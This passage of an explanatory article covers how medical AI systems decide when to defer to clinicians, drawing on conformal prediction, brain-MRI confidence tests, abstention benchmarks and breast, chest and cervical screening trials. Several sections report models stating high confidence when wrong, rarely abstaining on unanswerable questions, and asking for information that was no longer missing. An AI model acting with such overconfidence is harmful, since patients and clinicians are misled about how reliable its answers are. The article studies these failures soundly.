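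Better ranking needs new information. Byun and colleagues added a score for how likely an answer was to have no basis in the image, which raised the area by 0.053 on average. Another option is to change the model's training. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to teach a report-writing model to state its confidence. Before training, reports with the top confidence of 10 scored hardly better on quality than all those rated 6 or more (0.447 against 0.426). After training, the scores were 0.642 and 0.471, although only 53 reports still got a 10. Tang and Chen had a small open model assign a probability to each option on a list of possible decisions instead of writing its answer as text. This reduced calibration error by up to a factor of ten and left accuracy about the same.

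### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction takes a different approach, which doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, apply it to medical exam questions, and the same recipe works for diagnoses. It starts with a calibration set, say 1,000 past cases whose diagnoses are known. For each case x with true diagnosis y, compute

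s(x, y) = 1 − f(x, y)

where f(x, y) is the probability the model gave to y. A high s means that the model thought the truth unlikely. Then find the value q that 90% of the 1,000 cases do not exceed (strictly, the cut-off sits one case higher). For a new patient, the prediction set contains every diagnosis whose s is at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A model that gives pneumonia 70%, heart failure 20% and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 10% would produce a set containing pneumonia and heart failure. One possible deferral rule is to hand over every case whose set has more than one diagnosis.

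If the new case is like the calibration cases, the set is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new case's s is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of calibration cases, so there is a 90% chance that it falls at or below the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the model is terrible, but a worse model will have larger sets and defer more often.

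The guarantee holds only on average across all cases. In the invented screening round, software that labelled every mammogram normal would easily meet it and still miss all 60 cancers. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among cases where the set has a single diagnosis, which the system would decide itself.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a related method, Learn-then-Test, which does limit selective risk. It tests 100 thresholds on labelled local cases, calculates an upper bound on each one's error rate to allow for chance, and keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the tolerance. For the invented round, with one missed cancer in 6,000 cleared exams, the bound would be about 0.8 per 1,000 at 95% confidence, nearly five times the observed rate, even if the programme had fixed its threshold in advance.

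With an error tolerance of 20%, which no clinic would accept, the best ready-made estimator let through 11.5% of answers about radiology images and none about pathology images. Retraining a probe on half of 1,000 labelled radiology questions raised the radiology figure to 37.6%. These results pool five models of very different quality. For each of the three most accurate models alone, the best ready-made estimator could let through about half of the radiology answers. But with a tolerance of 5%, no answers passed.

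Both methods assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, as if all the cases had been pooled and split at random. A new scanner can break this assumption, and so can counting related cases as separate ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had all five models answer each question, so the answers tended to be right or wrong together. When they treated the answers as independent anyway, one probe's approved coverage rose from 6.0% to 26.9%, but its error rate on new questions was 20.9%, above the tolerance. A hospital that counted 30 slices from one patient as 30 cases would make the same mistake.

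### Brain MRI: 3,888 slices and eight models

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest deferral rule a hospital could build around a chatbot. The system accepts the answer if the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise a clinician looks at the image.

Eight open-weight vision-language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, each assessed 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. For each slice, they had to say whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality and give their confidence from 0 to 100. Two were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Of the slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. Outlines in the public dataset mark tumour or treatment-related change in 840 of the patients' slices.

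The models were poor at the task. On the patients' slices, the average of their sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.51 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.50. Their confidence barely reflected this. MedGemma-4B, a version of Google's Gemma trained on medical data, had an average confidence of 0.95 but missed more than half of the lesions.

For each model, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues then tried every possible threshold on the patients' slices and recorded the largest share the model could accept within a given error target. At a target of 5%, no threshold worked for any model. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B could accept 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could accept more than 2.5%. At 20%, Qwen3.6-27B accepted 57.8%, Gemma-4-12B accepted 48.3%, and the rest accepted 3.4% or less. The search favored the models because it chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. Their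 failure to meet the 5% target is therefore strong evidence, but the 24.4% is a best case that might shrink on new patients.

Low accuracy alone can't explain the zeros. Qwen3.6-27B kept none of the patients' slices, even though it was right on 66.3% of them. If its confidence had ranked the right answers above the wrong ones, a threshold could have kept about 70% of the slices with 5% errors.

### Why the link to correctness reversed

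The likely reason is that confidence depended mostly on which answer the model gave. The pattern is clearest in Gemma-4-12B.

| Gemma-4-12B's answer | Average confidence | Right, among patients | Right, among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or abnormality | 0.970 | 83% | 0% |
| Neither | 0.905 | 44% | 100% |

The 44% follows from the published sensitivity and specificity. Across patients and volunteers combined, the model's average confidence when it answered "tumour" was 0.969 if it was right and 0.970 if it was wrong. So high confidence mainly indicated that the model had answered "tumour". That was the more reliable answer among the patients, most of whose slices did show something, but it was always wrong among healthy volunteers.

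Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate the two effects with an identity from probability theory. Let c be the stated confidence and let z equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let q be the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ the average confidence of "yes" and "no" answers, and PPV and NPV the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. Then

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + q · Cov(c, z | yes) + (1 − q) · Cov(c, z | no)

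The covariance on the left is positive if confidence tends to be higher when the answer is right. The term with PPV and NPV depends only on which answer the model gave. The last two terms measure whether right answers get more confidence than wrong answers of the same kind, and only these terms reflect self-knowledge.

For Gemma-4-12B, q(1 − q) is about 0.25 in both populations and μ₁ − μ₀ is 0.065. PPV − NPV is about 0.38 among patients, which makes the answer term roughly +0.006, and −1 among volunteers, which makes it roughly −0.016. The sign changes even though the model behaves the same way in both populations. The measured correlation among volunteers was −0.82. In all eight models the correlation had opposite signs in the two populations, although in two of the models it was close to zero.

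This suggests comparing any confidence threshold with a simple baseline that ignores confidence and accepts every "tumour" answer. At the 20% error target, the baseline kept 51.9% of the slices for Gemma-4-12B, compared with 48.3% for the best threshold. For MedGemma-4B, the baseline kept 35.2% and the best threshold kept none, apparently because the model was more confident in its "no" answers, which were less reliable. Confidence was still useful in some cases. Qwen3.6-27B's "tumour" answers were wrong 20.2% of the time, so the baseline narrowly missed the target, while a threshold met it and kept more than half of the slices. Gemma-4-12B could reach the 10% target only because its most confident "tumour" answers were somewhat more accurate than the rest.

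Ordinary recalibration would change none of these results, because it doesn't change how the answers are ranked. A hospital could rank the more reliable answer higher by recalibrating "yes" and "no" answers separately. But the ranking that suits the glioma clinic would be wrong for healthy people, because prevalence differs. When Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reweighted the patients' slices so that only 10% were positive, the share of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers that were wrong rose from 17% to 81%.

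Testing on healthy people alone would have been misleading. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target among the healthy volunteers without deferring any slices, but it found only 42% of the patients' lesions. Confidence also barely changed with the difficulty of the slice. Qwen3.6-27B's sensitivity nearly doubled between the smallest lesions and the largest, while its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

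The labels are the study's main weakness. The outlines came from several types of scan together, so a lesion may not be visible on the one slice the model received, and a reasonable answer would then count as an error. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues repeated the search for four models using only large lesions and negative slices well away from any outline, and still none met the 5% target. They studied only stated confidence, from models that had no further training for this task. Token probabilities might do better, and the German data on mammograms showed that purpose-built screening software can.

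### Answering without enough information

A language model can also choose to defer if the prompt gives it the option. Whether it does so when it should depends on how well it estimates its confidence and whether it acts on that estimate. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that a model may express low confidence in a diagnosis and answer anyway, because its training favours responding. Better confidence estimates would not fix that, but a hospital could ignore the model's choice and send the case to a clinician whenever the confidence score falls below the hospital's own threshold.

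Machcha and colleagues added an "abstain" option to medical exam questions and removed key details from some of them. Human annotators judged abstaining to be right for 77.6% of the incomplete questions they labelled, but the model abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where they judged it right. When the model did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, which is no better than abstaining at random. The sample was probably tiny, since all three percentages fit 49 questions with 7 abstentions, 5 of them justified. Across the wider benchmark, neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning helped much. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from exam questions and described abstaining as a safety-critical choice. Models still rarely abstained, even when the question was hidden from them.

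When information is missing in a clinic, it is often sensible to ask for it, so Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let models make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or pass the case to a clinician. They created 200 situations by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients. In 137 of these situations, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action. When all the evidence was revealed, Gemini made a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases, although none was left.

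In a closer look at Qwen, Yang and Wu found that it made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time when it chose what to ask, compared with 57.1% when it received a random piece of information instead. But its diagnoses were no more accurate when it chose (64.8% correct, compared with 66.7%). The difference in how often it made a diagnosis was of borderline significance.

They also compared the three options with a simple choice between deciding and abstaining. The third option prevented 14 of Qwen's 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 right ones. Qwen also made some new diagnoses, both right and wrong, in other cases. Overall, it diagnosed 108 cases instead of 137, and its selective risk (the error rate among diagnosed cases) rose from about 23% to 28%, although deferral is meant to lower it. The result may not generalise, because the test used synthetic patients and a single model.

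Giving models good information reduces confident errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that, on written radiology questions, adding relevant evidence written by clinicians cut dangerous overconfidence from 8.0% to 1.6%. However, errors of all kinds fell by nearly the same factor, from 26.5% to 5.9%, so the models may have been right more often without getting better at recognizing their remaining mistakes.

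### Results on frontier models

The results above on thresholds for general-purpose models reading medical images come only from open-weight models with at most 38 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models, often called frontier models, are much more accurate, and researchers have mostly tested them in other ways.

Vals AI stopped adding new models to its leaderboard for MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, because scores had levelled off, with the leader at 96.5% in April 2026. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked an answer 55% of the time, GPT-5.4 64%, and Claude Opus 4.7 81%. A prompt that stressed safety reduced the average rate across all five models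 from about 70% to 48%, mostly with little loss of accuracy on normal questions.

Removing the right answer from exam questions is a rather artificial test, since in practice nobody has to choose from a list of wrong diagnoses. Handler and colleagues also tested the models on more realistic conversations, graded mainly by other AI models. When a message lacked important context but contained no sign of danger, the models gave specific guidance too early in 73% to 96% of cases. When the message suggested an emergency, they did so in 5% to 36%. On another set of questions, which physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest failure rate, 59%, although it had the highest on the exam questions. How well a model abstains on one kind of task therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how well it abstains on another.

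The most relevant test for radiology is RadLE 2.0, from the CRASH Lab at India's Ashoka University. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the test gave 16 models 200 cases, asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 4, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. A right answer earns points according to its confidence, a wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone.

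Several models would have scored much better by answering less often. Under these rules a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so those models were answering cases they would probably get wrong. A clinic would want a far stricter standard. The Decoder adds that open-weight and specialised medical models did worst, attempting nearly every case, which suggests that the brain MRI results are too pessimistic for frontier models. But we can't tell from a total score how many cases Claude Fable 5 could decide with a 5% error rate, and newer models have come out since.

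### Four kinds of error in a self-estimate

The best threshold depends on how the self-estimate goes wrong as well as how often. In the simplest case, random error, the score scatters around the true risk without consistent bias, so two mammograms with the same risk get different scores and some cancers fall below the threshold by chance. Averaging several networks reduces the scatter that differs between them, but not the mistakes they share. Recalibration can't undo random error because the error changes how cases are ranked.

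Systematic overconfidence shifts all of a model's scores without changing their order. In the invented round, the 6,000 cleared exams contain 0.17 cancers per 1,000, but an overconfident model's scores might imply 0.02. This is harmless if the programme sets its threshold by counting missed cancers, but dangerous if it takes the scores at face value. Byun and colleagues corrected gaps of this kind with a simple curve.

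Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tuned on and those it now receives, changes the relationship between score and risk. A threshold can then become wrong with no change to the software, as happened in breast screening in Britain's National Health Service. In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Maximin Lange of King's College London describes models giving a patient from an unfamiliar setting the same confidence score as a textbook case. Conformal guarantees also stop holding under distribution shift.

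A change in prevalence alone can make a result misleading. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that a mammography AI that gives radiologists an estimate of its own reliability had a negative predictive value (the share of its "normal" results that are right) of 94.6%. Calling every woman in a screening population normal would achieve 99.4%. The test cases presumably included a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening population does, so the 94.6% figure can't be applied to screening.

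The remaining kind is uneven failure across patient groups, where the score is right on average but wrong for some people. Suppose the invented round is repeated 100 times, giving 600,000 cleared exams with 100 missed cancers. If a tenth of those exams are of women with very dense breasts, and 60 of the missed cancers are theirs, their risk after being cleared is 1 per 1,000, compared with 0.07 per 1,000 for everyone else. The overall rate is still 0.17 per 1,000, and a conformal guarantee for the whole population could hold. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty varied with the clinical specialty and the type of question. Differences between patient groups are therefore plausible, but the study did not measure them, and a single round with one missed cancer could not reveal them.

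## What happened when AI decided how radiology images were read?

The largest tests of deferral in radiology come from breast screening, and in nearly all of them the AI had two jobs. Its score determined how, or whether, radiologists read an exam. The AI also helped with the reading, by marking suspicious areas or by warning a radiologist who was about to pass a suspicious exam as normal. If a programme finds more cancers after introducing such a system, either job could be responsible. The studies below are ordered by how much the AI decided, starting with a simulation in which it decided nothing for real patients.

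### A simulation with two cut-offs

Leibig and colleagues reported results for many pairs of cut-offs, the lower one for clearing exams and the upper one for warning the radiologist, so the two jobs are fairly easy to separate. The next table gives some of the results for the 82,851 exams from the two sites that supplied no training data. The second column is the share of normal exams that would trigger a warning, as set on the tuning data.

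| Exams correctly cleared | False-warning target | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one radiologist, no AI) | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 73.8% | 2% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 63.0% | 2% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 44.5% | 2% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 63.0% | 1% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| 63.0% | 5% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

With the warnings held at 2%, clearing more exams lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. This was almost inevitable in a simulation like this one, because a radiologist who never sees an exam can't find a cancer on it or raise a false alarm. So the gain in sensitivity over the radiologist alone must have come from the warnings.

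Even that gain is smaller than it seems, because the records contained only cancers that double reading had found. A warning could help only when one radiologist had missed a cancer that the other had caught, so a programme that already used two readers would have found no extra cancers.

### PRAIM

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested a later version of the same company's software on real patients. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every exam, so the AI could not clear anyone. It tagged 56.7% of exams as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged an exam normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist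 to look again.

The safety net alert appeared on 2,233 exams, and radiologists changed their assessment on 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. According to the study, these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably a little overstated, because each exam had another reader who might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, and nobody yet knows how many cancers were among those.

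Overall, after adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Adjusted recall rates were almost the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The raw detection rates were much closer together than the adjusted ones, at 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without.

The adjustment was necessary because women weren't randomly assigned to the groups. Radiologists chose, exam by exam, whether to use the viewer with AI, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist when they chose. Some went through the tagged exams quickly in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer couldn't zoom all four images together for part of the study, and because colleagues' annotations didn't transfer well between viewers when a case went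 to a consensus conference. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy, healthy exams (59.4% had the tag, against 53.3% in the control group), which made the AI look less useful than it was.

The researchers replaced their original analysis with overlap weighting. If two radiologists receive 1,000 tagged exams and 1,000 untagged ones, and use the AI viewer for 800 of the tagged and 400 of the untagged, two thirds of their AI exams are tagged but only a quarter of their control exams are. Overlap weighting counts each exam read with the AI viewer according to the chance that the same radiologists would have read such an exam without it, and vice versa.

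| | Read with AI | Weight | Weighted count | Read without AI | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Not tagged | 400 | 0.6 | 240 | 600 | 0.4 | 240 |

After weighting, 40% of the exams in each group are tagged, and the comparison is fair with respect to the tag and the choice of radiologists. Weighting can't correct for things the researchers didn't record, such as a radiologist switching viewers because an exam looked awkward at first glance. Adding age, breast density and screening round to the adjustment didn't change the result, which is somewhat reassuring.

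A cruder check uses the published counts to compare the groups separately on exams the AI tagged as normal and on untagged exams. On untagged exams, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. On tagged exams, they found 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000. So the whole gain came from untagged exams. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers on tagged exams, but they found 20.

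There is only thin evidence that some radiologists were less careful when they saw the tag. The numbers are small, the mix of radiologists differed between the groups, and the AI group recalled slightly more of its tagged exams (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8).

PRAIM also recalculated its results as if the AI had cleared every tagged exam. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15.0% lower, and the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. When radiologists read the 154,891 tagged exams in the AI group, they made 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about six for the other exams.

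PRAIM is less informative about the benefit to patients. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000 and could be due to chance. The minimum follow-up was 200 days, too short to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Vara, which makes the software, employed some of the study's authors.

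### MASAI

In the MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned women, after their mammograms, to have their exams read with or without AI, so radiologists couldn't choose. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that in the AI group, the software, Transpara, scored each exam from 1 to 10. Only exams that scored 10, or 7.2% of the total, went to two radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.

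The radiologists in the AI group could see the score. For exams that scored 8 or more, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. They were told to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
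| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. At the 50 exams an hour that the trial's researchers assumed, doing 48,444 fewer readings would take nearly 970 fewer hours.

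The final results from Gommers and colleagues largely resolve the concern that having only one reader for most exams would lead to more interval cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

The study of AI-supported mammography screening did not show that interval cancers fell. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as a reduction, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The ASCO Post reports an absolute decrease of 0.21 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from an increase of 0.28 to a decrease of 0.70.

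Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. These figures count interval cancers, which appeared after screening, as missed. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group by the end of follow-up. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer.

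Some of that gap may be chance. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, so those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others may never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. The sensitivity figure counts them all as successes. Hernström and colleagues give some grounds for optimism, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and low-grade DCIS did not increase (three cases in each group). Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to follow the women through the next round, which should help show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier.

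Lång, Josefsson and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by score in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 women.

| Score | Exams | Readers | Cancers found | Per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

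Radiologists read about 5,000 exams in the lowest-scoring group for each cancer they found. If the AI had cleared those exams on its own, it would have saved about two thirds of the readings that remained in the trial's AI arm, but missed 6 of the 244 cancers. Any benefit from a radiologist noticing something else would also have been lost. But the table leaves out cancers that the single reader missed. In earlier retrospective studies of the same software, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, so most had scores that would have given them only one reader in MASAI.

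MASAI can't show how much of its result came from the sorting, because it changed the number of readers and gave radiologists AI help at the same time. That help included the scores, which the researchers displayed expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring exams and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. Lång told Allegretto that the team is running the AI on the control group's exams to compare radiologists with and without AI at the same level of risk.

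### AITIC

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and let the AI clear exams. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a paired design, in which each of 31,301 women's exams went through two reading strategies. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without AI, so no woman depended on the AI's decision. Under the AI strategy, exams that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, with the same cut-off for low risk.

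The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers (7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3). It also recalled 14.8% more women (5.5% instead of 4.8%). It failed the trial's test on recalls, which allowed a relative increase of 5%.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts behind these percentages. The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174, only the AI strategy found 54, and only the standard strategy found 24. Of the 24 cancers the AI strategy missed, 11 were in exams the AI had cleared. Radiologists using AI had read the other 13 exams and not recalled the women.

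The 19,917 exams that the AI cleared included at least 11 cancers, or 0.55 per 1,000. The 11 women were diagnosed because two radiologists had also read their exams in the usual way. Under the AI strategy alone, they would have received a normal result. This parallel reading also made it possible to count the missed cancers without waiting years for symptoms.

Testing both strategies on the same women also had drawbacks. The radiologists did about 85,000 readings in total, when ordinary screening would have required about 63,000, so the saving in workload was hypothetical. And because doctors treated the women whose cancers either strategy had found, the trial can't compare interval cancers between the strategies. These figures also exclude any cancers that both strategies missed, so 11 is a minimum.

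ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, describes the results a bit generously. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. But the 11 include only cancers on exams the AI cleared. A fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy. The company also says that 91% of the cancers missed by the AI strategy, which must mean 10 of the 11, had been found by only one of the two standard readers, so they were probably hard to see. It adds that Transpara is not certified to clear exams without a radiologist.

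The figure of 0.55 per 1,000 is an average over two kinds of image with very different rates. Of the women in AITIC, 17,333 had ordinary mammograms and 13,968 had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a series of thin slices. Nine of the 11 cancers on cleared exams were on tomosynthesis exams. The number of cleared exams of each kind can be calculated from the published workload reductions and used for a comparison with PRAIM and the first part of MASAI.

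| Exams the AI scored as low risk | Exams | Cancers found | Per 1,000 | Who read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 0.13 | Two radiologists, at least one using the AI viewer |
| PRAIM, control group | 107,164 | 25 | 0.23 | Two radiologists without AI |
| MASAI | 30,464 | 6 | 0.20 | One radiologist who saw the score |
| AITIC, mammograms | About 10,760 | 2 | 0.19 | Two radiologists without AI |
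| AITIC, tomosynthesis | About 9,150 | 9 | 0.98 | Two radiologists without AI |

For ordinary mammograms, the rates in the three studies are surprisingly similar, and all are close to the 0.17 per 1,000 of the invented round, although two cancers are far too few to estimate a rate. The tomosynthesis rate is about five times higher. Either the software ranks those exams less well, or radiologists find cancers on tomosynthesis that nobody could have found on a mammogram. In both cases, a cut-off that looks safe for one type of image may not be safe for the other.

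On mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 and recalled an extra 1.3% of women. Cancer detection and recall rates changed little on tomosynthesis, so a clinic using it would mainly have saved time.

### Clearing chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder for AI to clear as normal, since many of the people who have one in hospital are ill. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues evaluated ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that reports a chest X-ray as normal if its confidence is high enough and otherwise leaves it to a radiologist. The study covered 1,529 patients in Denmark, 1,100 of whom had abnormal X-rays.

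The AI identified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the original radiology reports. For critical abnormalities, sensitivity was 99.8% for the AI and 93.5% for the reports. The AI correctly cleared 120 normal X-rays, which was 28.0% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of all X-rays.

The AI's sensitivity was 99.1%, but 10 of the 130 chest X-rays it cleared were abnormal, a selective risk of 7.7%. That is hundreds of times the rate for cleared mammograms. The two rates aren't equivalent, because an abnormal chest X-ray may show nothing that needs treatment, and only one of the ten had a critical abnormality. The rate is high mostly because 72% of patients had abnormal X-rays, and at that prevalence even a very sensitive system will clear a fair number of abnormal X-rays relative to the normal ones.

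The low sensitivity of the radiologists' reports makes the AI look even better, but it may be partly an artefact of how the study counted misses. A radiologist may not mention a harmless scar that they know a patient has had for ten years, and the study would have counted that report as a miss. Radiologists also may not have missed the same ten X-rays as the AI.

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger test of ChestLink. Of 37,048 X-rays that clinicians had reported as normal, the software cleared 9,821, or 26.5%, close to the Danish figure. It also cleared 426 X-rays that clinicians had reported as abnormal. Only 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant, about 1.5 for every 1,000 X-rays cleared. The test treated the clinicians' reports as correct, so it couldn't detect disease that both they and the software had missed.

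Having AI clear normal chest X-rays saves less work than clearing exams in breast screening, where it could remove more than half of them. It should be more useful where most X-rays are normal. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the AI cleared 11.6% of X-rays from Danish outpatients. The researchers suggest a larger prospective study in which radiologists would still review every X-ray that the AI reports on its own. This would give patients the same protection as the parallel reading in AITIC.

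### Which job produced the gains

AITIC allows a direct calculation for breast screening, because both strategies covered the same women.

| Part of the AI strategy | Exams | Effect on cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 19,917 | −11 |
| Reading with AI help | 11,384 | +54 − 13 = +41 |
| Total | 31,301 | +30 |

Clearing exams missed some cancers, but AI help on the remaining exams found nearly four times as many as were missed. Part of the second row is ordinary variation between readers, since any two pairs of radiologists will disagree about some exams. But that variation alone should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, not 54 and 13. The roughly 220 extra recalls must also have come from the exams that radiologists read, because a cleared exam can't lead to a recall.

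MASAI supports the same conclusion. Lång and colleagues cite an older estimate that a second reader detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Removing that reader from more than 90% of exams should therefore have lowered detection slightly, if at all. Detection instead rose by 1.4 per 1,000, so AI help must have more than made up for any loss.

If this is right, AI help should also find more cancers in programmes where the AI neither defers nor clears any exams, and it seems to. The Córdoba unit had already tried AI as support for ordinary double reading, which Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) reported in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. According to Hernström and colleagues' summary of the results, detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recalls from 6.2% to 6.6%, with no reduction in workload. The comparison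 was with earlier patients, so it is weaker evidence than a trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates from AI-STREAM, a Korean study where one radiologist read each exam, of 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the other saw its findings only if the exam went to a consensus meeting. AI and one radiologist detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from showing radiologists the AI's findings while they read, though they note that the two studies also used different software.

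Deferral mainly saved time. It can also reduce false alarms. In PRAIM's recalculation, clearing the tagged exams would have removed about one recall in eight. In the invented round, clearing 6,000 exams saves 12,000 of the 20,000 readings that double reading requires, and loses at most one cancer. A single radiologist would miss about eight of the other 59, so AI help with reading the remaining exams could find far more cancers than clearing would lose.

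The sorting itself might help radiologists find cancers. In AITIC, the exams that radiologists read under the AI strategy contained about 21 cancers per 1,000, compared with 8 per 1,000 among all the women. People who expect to find something tend to look harder and raise more false alarms, and the AI strategy did increase both detection and recalls. Deferral could therefore account for some of the 41 extra cancers. A trial could test this by giving one group of radiologists the sorted exams without scores or marks, and another group the same exams with them.

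## What has been tried in pathology?

Pathologists diagnose disease from cells and tissue, and their laboratories had machines that could clear cases long before deep learning. In cervical screening, a laboratory checks a smear of cells from each woman's cervix for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer. The great majority of smears contain none, so pathologists face much the same problem as radiologists do in breast screening.

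### Smears that nobody reads

FocalPoint, a system from the US company Becton Dickinson descended from a 1990s machine, scans each slide and ranks it by how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. It marks the lowest-ranked slides, up to 25% of the total, as "no further review", and the laboratory can report and file these as negative without anyone looking at them. For each of the other slides, it directs a cytoscreener (a technician who reads smears) to ten small areas. If any of them contains abnormal cells, the cytoscreener reads the whole slide.

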